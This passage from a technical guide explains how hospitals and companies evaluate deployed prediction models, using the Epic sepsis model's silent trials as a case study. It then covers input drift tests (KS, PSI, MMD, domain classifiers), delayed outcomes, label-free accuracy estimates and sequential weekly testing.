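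To choose a threshold, staff need to know how much work each option involves. In the Mass General Brigham trial, a threshold of 9 caught 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases and flagged 21.2% of visits. Over the 168 days of the trial, the nine hospitals would have had a total of about 250 flagged patients a day, about 29 of whom had sepsis. If a nurse needed ten minutes to check each flagged patient, the checks would take about 42 hours of staff time a day.

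A higher threshold that caught 60% of cases had a PPV of 20%. It would have flagged about 104 patients a day, of whom 21 had sepsis. The lower threshold would have found about eight more cases a day but added about 146 patients to check, or roughly 19 checks for each extra case. Its average of 8.7 checks per case understates the work needed to find those extra cases. Whether the extra cases justify the work depends on how many of them doctors would have recognised anyway, and on what else the nurses would have done with the time.

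A hospital can also start from the workload it can manage. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department model whose developers aimed to find 80% of sepsis patients with no more than 15 false alerts a day. On 93,733 later visits, the model found 76.4% of sepsis patients and raised false alerts on 4.7% of patients without sepsis, or about ten a day. Because the developers had set both targets beforehand, anyone could see that the model met the limit on false alerts and narrowly missed the target for cases found.

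### Counting patients or counting predictions

The figures in the table above count each hospital visit once. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, so staff on a ward may experience it very differently than the figures suggest.

Suppose a hospital checks each patient's score once an hour. One patient's score passes the threshold in hour 2 and stays above it until sepsis begins in hour 12. Another patient never develops sepsis but has a score above the threshold for 20 hours. If the hospital counts one alert per patient, one alert is correct and one is false, so the PPV is 50%. If it instead counts every hourly score above the threshold as an alert, and an alert is correct only if sepsis begins within the next eight hours, the first patient has eight correct alerts and two that came too early, and the second has 20 false ones. The PPV is then 8 out of 30, or 27%.

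*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026, preprint) measured the difference at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Version 2 ran silently, without local tuning, during 31,951 hospitalisations, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The threshold was 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

| How they scored the model | AUROC | PPV | False alerts per correct alert |
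|---|---|---|---|
| Once per hospitalisation | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Every hour, for sepsis in the next eight hours | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |
| Every hour, with alerts muted for eight hours after each alert | 0.53 | Not given | Not given |

Scoring once per hospitalisation favours the model because researchers choose in hindsight which score to count. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began, which discards any false alerts earlier in the stay. For everyone else, they used the highest score of the whole stay, so a false alert at any time counted. But half of these patients left within 4.7 hours, compared with a median stay of 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for a false alert.

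The hourly method compares patients at the same hour of their stay, and the 0.62 is an average across those hours. By the second day, most of the healthy patients who were easy to rank have gone home, and the model has to rank patients who are all fairly ill. The Berlin sepsis study found a smaller effect of the same kind in its US data.

Muting is meant to spare staff from repeated alerts. Tuttle and colleagues think it lowered the AUROC because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which then mutes the alerts closer to the event. The AUROC of 0.53 may overstate the harm on a ward where nurses keep watching a patient after the first alert, because the calculation doesn't account for that. Still, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should apply the same muting rule to the stored scores before it judges the model.

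Other studies found a smaller drop. Counting individual predictions, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight. Both studies used locally tuned models, which may have improved the results. They also appear to have pooled the scores from all hours instead of averaging hour by hour, so the model would score higher for ranking a patient about to develop sepsis above a healthy one who had just arrived.

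The number of false alerts rose in those studies too. In the four-system study, staff would have had to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours. In Houston, version 1 had a PPV of 31.4%, or about 2 false alerts for each correct one, when sepsis at any time during the stay counted. The PPV fell to 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one, when sepsis had to begin within six hours.

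How a hospital should count alerts depends on what staff do in response to them. If the first alert adds a patient to a watch list and later ones have no effect, counting each stay once is reasonable. If every alert interrupts a nurse, the hospital should count every alert. The preprint's main lesson is that a model can have an AUROC of 0.86 during the same months that 24 of every 25 of its alerts on the ward are false.

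### The case for version 2

Wong and colleagues scored both versions on the same patients, and version 2 did better than version 1 at every site, at every threshold and on every measure. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its PPV from 7% to 14%.

Epic can fairly object when critics judge its current prediction tools by studies of older versions. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports on a review of 22 studies of Epic's tools, in which the sepsis model had an average AUROC of 0.65. An Epic spokesperson replied that the studies mostly covered first-generation models and that hospitals can now tune the sepsis model to their own patients.

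How much tuning helps is less clear. The 2026 study covers only tuned copies, so it doesn't show how the untuned model would have done at the same sites. The untuned model at Tufts had an AUROC of 0.86 per hospitalisation, in the middle of the range for the tuned copies, but the patients and methods differed. A hospital could measure the difference at its own site by running a tuned and an untuned copy silently on the same patients.

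The comparison between the versions also has a weakness, because version 2's alerts were live during the study while version 1 ran in the background. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the study's definition of sepsis. Some of version 2's alerts may therefore have counted as correct partly because of the orders they prompted. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off for a study. A hospital in that position can still run the new version silently while the old one stays live.

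### Writing the rule for going live

By the end of a silent trial, the people who ran it have spent months on the model and may want to use it. A rule written before the trial makes it harder for them to excuse a poor result. For example, a hospital might decide that the model will go live in the emergency department only if, over eight weeks, it meets all of these conditions:

- It catches at least 55% of sepsis cases before a doctor orders cultures, antibiotics or a lactate test, with patients who had no usable score counted as missed.
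- It raises no more than 20 alerts a day after muting.
- It returns a score within 30 minutes of arrival for at least 95% of patients.

These numbers are hypothetical, and each hospital has to choose its own. The rule should also specify who makes the decision and what happens if the model meets only some of the conditions.

The hospital should choose the threshold using data from the first part of the silent period and apply the rule to data from the second, for the same reason that developers should not use a model's test score to choose its settings.

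The trial also has to last long enough. Estimating a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 sepsis cases. The Tufts hospitals together saw about 14 cases a day and would have needed less than a month. A small hospital with one case a day would need about a year, so it might have to accept a wider margin of error or pool its results with similar hospitals. A short trial also misses seasonal changes such as winter flu.

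A model that passes should start in a limited pilot. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot with limited system privileges, explicit human approval of the system's actions and a fallback that staff have tested. For sepsis alerts, the fallback might be the screening checklist that nurses used before. Someone must also have the authority to switch the alerts off, as one US hospital did in 2020.

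### Whether the alerts help patients

A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly notes that such a trial can suggest that a system will save time but cannot directly show it.

An accurate alert may also add little if doctors already know the patient has sepsis. In the 2021 study of version 1, the model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. These patients, 7% of the sepsis cases, were the ones an alert was most likely to help. Anyone running a silent trial can calculate this percentage, and it is a better guide to the possible benefit than the AUROC.

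Dutta and colleagues found only one study that linked the Epic model to a possible improvement in outcomes. It compared one hospital before and after the alerts began, and the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterwards. They consider the risk of bias high, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and because staff looking harder for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases.

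The second problem alone can produce a large apparent benefit. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis cases a year, and 200 of those patients die. After the alerts begin, it records the same 1,000 cases and 200 deaths, plus 500 mild cases with 20 deaths. The death rate falls from 20% to 14.7%, and the odds of death fall by about 31%, even though the alerts have not saved anyone.

Results for other sepsis models are encouraging but have similar weaknesses. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced a model, but this was also a before-and-after comparison. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis* reviewed nine papers on deaths after hospitals began using such models. All nine reported fewer deaths, and the fall was statistically significant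 in five, but only one research group adjusted for differences between the earlier and later patients.

Evidence of benefit is also scarce for medical AI in general. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration.

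After a silent trial, a hospital group can get better evidence by switching the alerts on at different hospitals in a random order. It can then compare death rates among all patients admitted with a suspected infection, whether or not anyone later recorded sepsis, so that extra diagnoses of mild sepsis don't lower the rate. Death rates at the hospitals still waiting for the alerts would show any improvement that was happening anyway.

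## Watching the inputs for change

Staff can look for problems in a released model's inputs immediately, but they may have to wait months for the true outcomes before they can count its errors. They should first check for faulty data, and only then use statistics to find out whether the cases themselves have changed.

### Plain data checks

A program can apply simple rules to each record, or to each day's records, before the model makes a prediction. A hospital might use these:

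| Check | Example of a rule | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Missing fields | At most 2% of blood pressures are blank | A new form no longer asks for the value |
| Units | Body temperature is between 30 and 45 | A ward has started sending Fahrenheit |
| Ranges | Age is between 0 and 120 | A birth date has the wrong century |
| New categories | Every ward code is on the current list | The hospital has renamed a ward |
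| Late feeds | The newest laboratory result is under an hour old | The connection to the laboratory has failed |
| Volume | Between 900 and 1,300 records arrive each day | A filter is discarding records |

Faults of this kind are common. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 people who build or run such systems in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Faulty data was the main type of failure in six of the seven groups. One team found that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data, apparently for months. Another noticed that its model was handling far fewer requests than usual, and traced this to an input that was arriving empty.

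These checks come before statistical tests partly because they find problems sooner. Suppose the ward that sends Fahrenheit supplies 2% of the hospital's records. The rule in the table rejects the ward's first reading, while a standard statistical comparison of old and new temperatures would need roughly 9,200 records in each group to detect a difference of two percentage points.

Faulty data can make the statistics misleading. If software fills every gap with the column's average, the average will stay the same even when half the values are missing. An alert about a broken feed usually has a definite cause that someone can fix that day, whereas a statistical change may come from a fault, a holiday or a new kind of patient.

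Simple rules miss some faults. If a 75-kilogram patient's weight arrives in pounds, a range check will accept the value, 165, because it is a plausible weight in kilograms. But if a whole clinic switches to pounds, its typical recorded weight more than doubles, and a comparison with earlier records will show this immediately.

### Comparing old and new values of one input

Such a comparison needs a reference window, which is a set of past inputs, and a live window, such as the past week's inputs. The training data are the right reference for checking whether the site resembles the data the model learned from. Records from the silent trial are better for detecting later changes, because they already include any differences present on the first day.

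A reference window that moves forward in time can hide slow changes. If the share of older patients rises by one percentage point a month, comparing each month with the previous one will show almost nothing, even though the share rises by 12 points in a year. A fixed reference shows the slow change, but it also picks up ordinary seasonal differences, such as those between January and August. To account for these, staff can also compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

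The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the two windows on one numerical input. For every value z, it takes the share of cases at or below z in each window, and then finds the largest gap between the two shares:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_live(z)|

If 50% of past patients were aged 40 or under and only 35% of new ones are, D is at least 0.15. The test gives the probability of a gap at least that large if both windows came from the same population. To be significant at the usual 5% level, D has to reach about 0.19 with 100 cases in each window, 0.06 with 1,000, and 0.002 with a million. A small clinic could therefore miss the change in age, while a large website would get alerts about differences too small to matter.

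Testing many inputs creates false alarms. With 100 unrelated inputs and a 5% level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each test here uses a level of 0.05%. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but makes real changes harder to detect. With 1,000 cases in each window, the gap has to reach about 0.09 instead of 0.06. Running the tests every day adds more false alarms, just as repeated accuracy checks do.

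Testing inputs one at a time also misses changes in how they vary together. If tall patients used to be heavier and no longer are, the distributions of height and weight can each stay the same. Such tests can also miss small changes in a single input. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to records of US criminal defendants. The model's false-positive rate rose, but a detector that examined inputs separately did not flag the change in age.

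### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) divides an input's values into groups and compares each group's share in the two windows:

PSI = Σ (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

Suppose 50% of a bank's past applicants had low incomes, 30% middle and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%.

| Income | Reference | Live | Contribution to the PSI |
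|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 35% | −0.15 × ln(0.70) = 0.054 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Total | | | 0.14 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change worth investigating, and above 0.25 means a large change. The bank's PSI of 0.14 would count as moderate.

These levels are conventions with little justification. The formula includes neither the number of cases nor the model's errors, so staff cannot use a fixed level to judge whether a change is due to chance or does any harm. Random variation alone gives an unchanged input a PSI above zero. With ten equal groups, a very large reference window and 100 live cases, that PSI averages about 0.09 and exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time. With 100,000 live cases, it would almost never exceed 0.0003, so a real change could produce a PSI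 far above what chance would explain and still count as "little change".

The PSI also depends on how the analyst groups the data. If the bank merges middle and high incomes, the shares go from 50% and 50% to 35% and 65%, and the PSI falls from 0.14 to 0.09. This changes the result from "moderate" to "little change" for the same applicants. A group that is empty in one window makes the PSI infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding a small number to each share, but the choice of number is also arbitrary.

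A bank can set better levels from its own history. It can calculate the PSI for pairs of past months in which the model worked well, using the same groups and a similar number of cases, then investigate any new value higher than nearly all of those. This controls the number of false alarms but does not measure harm.

### Comparing all the inputs together

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases instead of single inputs. It needs a measure of similarity, which is usually 1 for two identical cases and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The calculation then uses three averages over pairs of cases:

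MMD² = similarity within the reference window + similarity within the live window − 2 × similarity between the windows

If both windows come from the same population, two cases from different windows are on average as alike as two from the same window, so the result is close to zero. The analyst shuffles the cases between the windows many times, recalculating the result each time, to see how large a value chance could produce.

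MMD can detect changes in combinations of inputs, but it is slow because it compares every pair of cases. Two windows of 1,000 cases contain about 2 million pairs, and two windows of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. MMD also becomes less sensitive as the number of inputs grows, and the result does not show which input changed.

Another method is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell old cases from new ones. The analyst trains it on half of each window and tests it on the other half. If the windows are the same size and nothing has changed, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy above about 53% is unlikely to be due to chance. The analyst must first remove dates and record numbers, because the classifier could use them to identify the new cases perfectly even if nothing relevant had changed.

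A domain classifier needs plenty of data because half of it goes to training. Zafar and colleagues also object that the classifier signals a change without showing which inputs changed. Its accuracy score doesn't show this, but staff can look at the cases it most confidently labels as new and try to work out what they have in common.

### Which detector works best

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these methods, except the PSI, on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They altered only the test images, in ten ways. Some alterations added noise, or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others made tiny changes designed to fool the model, removed images of one class, or combined several alterations. For most types of alteration, they changed 10%, 50% or all of the affected images. They repeated each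 experiment on five random splits of the data and gave the detectors between 10 and 10,000 test images.

They also tried running the tests on simplified versions of the images. One version was the output of the model itself. A digit classifier returns ten probabilities for each image, one per digit, so the researchers ran a KS test on each of the ten and applied the Bonferroni correction. This did best overall:

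| Detector | Changes detected with 100 images | With 1,000 | With 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on the raw pixels | 28% | 55% | Not run |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Part of the reason is probably that there are fewer tests. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so after the correction for multiple tests, the p-value for a pixel must be below about 0.006%, while the p-value for one of the ten outputs only has to be below 0.5%. Operators already have the model's outputs, so they can test them without building anything new.

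Detection rates varied widely with the type of change. With 1,000 images, the best detector found 97% of the strongest rotations, movements and enlargements, but only 40% of the cases in which images of one class were missing and 10% of those with faint noise. Missing images are hard to notice because, with ten equal classes, removing a tenth of the images in one class lowers its share only from 10% to about 9%. Changes that affected few images were also harder to detect. With 1,000 images, the same detector found 84% of changes when they were applied to all the images they could affect, and 54% when they were applied to a tenth of them.

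These percentages depend on the mix of alterations the researchers chose, so a hospital or bank should not expect the same rates. All the data were images, and most of the changes were artificial. Rabanser and colleagues also note that consecutive cases in live data tend to resemble each other. Ordinary tests assume independent cases, so they may give too many alarms on such data.

### A change in the inputs is different from a loss of accuracy

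A detector can correctly flag a change in the inputs even though the model is working as well as ever. Suppose a bank's model is wrong about 8% of branch applicants and 8% of phone applicants. The bank closes most of its branches, and the share of phone applicants rises from 20% to 80%. The PSI for this input is 1.66, more than six times the level for a large change, but the model's error rate is still 8%.

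Rabanser and colleagues found real examples of harmless changes. They trained a model to recognise 100 objects photographed from one side, then showed it photographs from the other side. Their tests detected the change, but the model's accuracy did not suffer. The tests also found a harmless difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, which researchers had generally treated as random samples of the same data. Using a domain classifier, they traced this difference to the digit 6, which leaned slightly further to the right in the training set.

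The opposite case is more dangerous. A factory uses a model that predicts a machine will fail within the week if it vibrates strongly. The factory then installs a new kind of bearing that tolerates vibration but can seize without warning.

| | Old bearings | New bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that vibrate strongly | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, machines that fail | 80 | 10 |
| Other machines | 900 | 900 |
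| Of these, machines that fail | 9 | 79 |
| Share of alerts that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 10% |
| Share of failures the model predicts | 90% | 11% |

This is pure concept shift. The same number of machines vibrate, so every statistic about the input is unchanged. The model's outputs are also unchanged, because they depend only on its inputs, and the total number of failures is still 89. No test of the inputs or outputs could detect the problem, however many machines the factory had. To detect it, the factory has to compare predictions with actual failures, or have an entry for bearings in its dependency list.

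### Why monitor the inputs anyway

Input monitoring is still worthwhile because many failures show up in the inputs, including the broken feeds that the focus groups described. Concept shift also often comes with other changes. When shoppers emptied US stores in March 2020, the mix of products people ordered and the chance of finding them changed at about the same time. An alert about the change in orders would have been a reason to check the predictions.

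Inputs also show when the model is extrapolating. If a temperature is higher than any in the training data, staff can treat that day's forecast with caution, without waiting to find out whether it was wrong.

To save expert time after an alert, Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases that the domain classifier is most confident are new, and checking the model's answers on those. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the cases was enough to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Because these are the most unusual cases, poor results on them may overstate the model's loss of accuracy across all cases.

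An input alert should prompt an investigation rather than automatic retraining, which would be riskier. One practitioner told Leest and colleagues that data from a temporary event sometimes got into the training set, the retrained model adapted to it, and performance fell when the event ended.

### What operators do now

Six of the seven focus groups tracked summaries of the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it flagged, and five tracked summaries of the inputs at the moment of prediction. Only two had written rules for plausible values. One of those teams expected about 5% of cases to be positive and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of trouble. Other teams relied mainly on colleagues to notice something odd and complain.

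Practitioners could easily detect changes but found them hard to interpret. One said the measurements "naturally go up or down". Teams had no systematic record of outside events, so they asked business analysts whether a sales campaign or a supply problem could explain a change. A dependency list with dates would let them answer some of these questions.

False alarms were another complaint. One team responded only when several signals moved together, such as a rise in missing values and a shift in the predictions. If two unrelated signals each give a false alarm on 5% of days, both will on only 0.25% of days. But this approach misses any fault that affects only one signal.

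Leest and colleagues recruited a small sample for their focus groups through LinkedIn, online communities and their own contacts. They relied on what participants told them and did not examine the teams' dashboards or alert settings.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey, found a similar emphasis on what is easy to observe. Of the 94 sources it reviewed, 39 were websites for monitoring tools. Changes in inputs and predictions were among the most frequently monitored properties, while only two sources covered concept shift. This difference is partly due to terminology, since a tool that measures accuracy against real outcomes can reveal concept shift even if its description doesn't use the term.

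There is little evidence that the tools work in practice. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or in controlled conditions, and nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The review counts publications and products, so it is a better guide to what is available than to what organisations do.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reached similar conclusions by asking practitioners. In its report AI 800-4, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, industry and universities. They distinguish gaps, which are areas that have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. These are the ones that bear most directly on input monitoring:

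| Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|
| No trusted guidelines or standards for monitoring methods | Detecting drift and declining performance |
| No established baselines and thresholds for performance | Too few reliable labels to check outputs against |
| Poor sharing of information between developers and users | Monitoring needs differ with each use |
| Little visibility into models and their data | The cost of computing and staff |

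The report focuses on generative AI systems and does not measure how common each problem is. Its findings may apply even more strongly to these systems than to the models in the examples above, because an analyst has to convert free text into numbers before using a KS test or PSI, and the result depends on the conversion method.

Participants also said that organisations were often unsure what to monitor and had no clear plan for responding to anomalies. Better detectors would not solve that problem. Before switching on an alert, an organisation needs to decide who will receive it, which records that person will look at first, and how soon.

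## Measuring accuracy when outcomes arrive late or never

To know whether a model is making more mistakes, staff need the true outcomes of at least some recent cases, because an alert about the model's inputs cannot show this. If a person can tell the right answer by looking at a case, the most reliable method is to have people label a random sample.

### Labelling a random sample

Suppose a company uses a model to pick out complaints from its customers' emails. The model's error rate was 5% at release, and the company wants to know if it has risen to 8%. The number of labels it needs is:

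n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. Setting z₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The company needs about 380 labels, or 32 hours of work at five minutes each. Detecting a rise from 5% to only 6% would take about 3,100 labels.

Labellers also make mistakes. If they are wrong about 3% of emails at random, a model with a true error rate of 5% will appear to be wrong 7.7% of the time. The company should measure the original error rate with the same labellers and instructions, or it may mistake labelling errors for a decline in the model's accuracy.

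A random sample is inefficient for measuring how many complaints the model misses. If 2% of emails are complaints, 380 random emails will include about eight. Staff can't find missed complaints by labelling only the emails the model flagged, though this takes less work and they may have checked those emails already. The company can instead sample flagged and unflagged emails separately and weight the results by each group's share of all emails. Suppose the model flags 500 of 10,000 emails, and staff label 200 from each group, finding 40 errors among the flagged emails and four among the others. The estimated overall error rate is then 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.9%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 11%.

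### When the outcome takes months

A lender cannot know when it makes a loan whether the borrower will repay it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of delayed outcomes. A bank may confirm fraud only after an investigation, a customer's report or a reversed payment. A subscription company learns that a customer has left only after a period of inactivity, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. The delay can reach two years in the loan data in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), where the label is serious delinquency within that period.

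The first outcomes to arrive are not a random sample. If a model predicts whether a loan will default within a year, a default in month three is known right away, but a loan in good standing has no outcome until the year ends. After three months, every loan with a known outcome is therefore a default.

A lender can avoid this bias by comparing loans of the same age. Suppose its model predicts that 600 of 10,000 new loans will default within a year, and a fifth of first-year defaults have usually come in the first three months. The lender should then expect about 120 defaults by that point. If it sees 200, the difference is far too large to be chance. Either the model is underestimating risk, and the year may end with about 1,000 defaults, or borrowers are defaulting earlier than usual. Payment holidays would delay defaults and make a failing model look sound. The comparison gives the lender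 a warning nine months early, but only if defaults still follow the usual timing.

### Three ways to estimate accuracy without labels

A label-free estimate is an estimate of current accuracy made without knowing the true outcomes.

**Average confidence** uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose a fraud model flags payments with a probability of at least 0.5:

| Payment | Probability of fraud | Prediction | Probability that the prediction is right |
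|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Fraud | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | Fraud | 0.8 |
| C | 0.3 | Not fraud | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | Not fraud | 0.9 |

The last column averages 0.825, so the estimated accuracy is 82.5%. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) gives formulas for estimating other measures from the same probabilities, using the expected numbers of correct alerts, false alerts, missed cases and correct rejections. The two alerts contain an expected 1.7 frauds, so the estimated PPV is 85%. The two unflagged payments contain an expected 0.4 frauds, so the estimated sensitivity is 1.7/2.1, or 81%.

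The method assumes that the model is calibrated on current cases. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out that scores calibrated on one period's labelled data may not stay calibrated after the cases change. In the earlier example of the clinic and the general practice, averaging the uncorrected scores would make the model's alerts in the practice look far more reliable than they were.

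**Thresholded confidence** estimates accuracy without assuming that each confidence score is a correct probability. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which starts with labelled data that the model did not train on. If the model is right on 90% of these cases, the threshold is the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 84% of new cases exceed the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on the new data is 84%. The method assumes that the share of cases above the threshold will still match the model's accuracy on the new data.

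**Importance weighting** reuses old labelled cases but gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common:

weight(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In an earlier example, a model erred on 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones, and the share of older patients rose from 10% to 50%. To estimate the new error rate from the old data, the analyst gives each older patient a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. The weighted error rate is 17.5%, which equals the model's error rate on the new mix of patients. The method assumes covariate shift and needs old examples of every kind of new case. Even then, large weights make the estimate noisy. In this example, a tenth of the old cases carry half of the total weight. For label shift, the analyst weights by outcome instead of by input.

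### How far the estimates miss

Garg and colleagues compared these methods on image and text collections with known true labels. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they recalibrated each model on its original data.

| New data | Average confidence | Importance weighting | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
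| New ImageNet-style photographs | 6.0 | 6.5 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same kinds as in training | 10.5 | 11.1 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 27.0 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new kinds | 29.9 | 31.5 | 18.3 |

The last two rows cover new kinds within a known class, such as dog breeds that were absent from the training data. All three methods did worst there, which is also when an operator most needs a warning. Without recalibration, the average-confidence estimate was off by 18.1 points on the ImageNet-style photographs instead of 6.0. The importance weighting in this test used only the model's confidence to identify which cases had become more common, so a version that used more of the inputs might do better or worse.

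Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many cases, so thresholded confidence is not always the best choice. The ranking depended heavily on the case. The researchers used synthetic data with covariate shift, which suits average confidence. Two of the four work for NannyML, a company whose software makes such estimates.

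Most of these results concern accuracy, which can be a poor guide when one outcome is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) tested estimates of other measures on 197 shifts, most of them artificial changes to photographs and seven of them collections of skin images from other institutions. The models had trained on data in which some classes were much rarer than others. Such models tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones, and a single correction for all classes can widen that gap.

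| Measure | Average miss, one correction for all classes | Average miss, separate correction for each class |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Sensitivity | 20.4 points | 15.0 points |
| PPV | 31.2 points | 27.0 points |

These figures are averages over several methods. The best method with separate corrections estimated accuracy with an error of 2.9 points. But PPV estimates have been off by 27 points on average, so a hospital that cares about false alerts should not rely on them.

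A broken data feed can make an estimate worse than no estimate at all. Leest and colleagues used a public dataset from a music streaming service to predict which users would cancel. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines PPV and sensitivity, and compared two causes of an apparent fall in listening:

| Cause | Error if staff assume F1 has not changed | Error of importance weighting |
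|---|---|---|
| More users really were inactive | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half of the users | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Importance weighting gave almost exact estimates when users really were less active. But when a data fault recorded their activity as zero, the method treated them like the inactive users in the old data, even though many were still listening and unlikely to cancel. This is another reason to run simple data checks first.

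### Why no method works for every shift

The same new inputs can be consistent with very different error rates. Suppose a model predicts pneumonia for every patient who coughs. In the old data, 10% of patients had pneumonia, and 80% of them coughed, compared with 20% of the others, so the model was wrong about 20% of patients. Now half of all patients cough.

A hospital may see more patients with coughs because it has opened a clinic for them. If a cough is still as strong a sign of pneumonia as before, the change is called covariate shift. A pneumonia outbreak could also bring in more patients with coughs, and this is label shift if people with pneumonia are as likely to cough as before.

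| | Covariate shift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 17% | 50% |
| Share of alerts that are correct (PPV) | 31% | 80% |
| Error rate | 36% | 20% |

The inputs and the model's outputs are identical in both columns, so no calculation based on them can show which column is right. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions, the old labelled data and the new inputs determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine the new relation between input and outcome. Any method of estimating accuracy that is right under one kind of shift will therefore be wrong under some other kind.

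Concept shift may not change the inputs, as with the factory's new bearings. Average confidence would then stay the same, the same share of cases would exceed the confidence threshold, and every importance weight would equal 1. All three methods would therefore give the same accuracy estimate as before.

Some researchers have tried to weaken the assumptions. *Estimating Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) presents a method for when the outcome and a few inputs shift together. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts to covariate shift in tabular data. Each still depends on an assumption that the operator cannot check without labels.

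A falling accuracy estimate is therefore a good reason to label a sample, but a steady one is weak evidence that accuracy has held up. Zafar and colleagues add that an estimate based on the model's confidence cannot show why performance has fallen or which groups the fall affects.

### Checking every week without constant false alarms

If a company labels and tests a new sample every week, false alarms add up, just as they do when staff test many inputs. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. The Bonferroni correction would fix this, but each week's sample would then need about 910 labels instead of 380 to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%. Pooling all the labels so far and repeating an ordinary test each week also produces too many false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a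 deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with a method that should be wrong 10% of the time. Its false alarm rate was 10% when they looked once, but soon exceeded 10% when they looked repeatedly as data came in.

A sequential test allows staff to look as often as they like. One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with £1 and bets on every labelled case that the error rate is above 5%. Each time the model is wrong, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1.6 (0.08/0.05). Each time it is right, the money shrinks by a factor of 0.968 (0.92/0.95). If the true error rate is 5%, the game is fair, because the average factor is 1:

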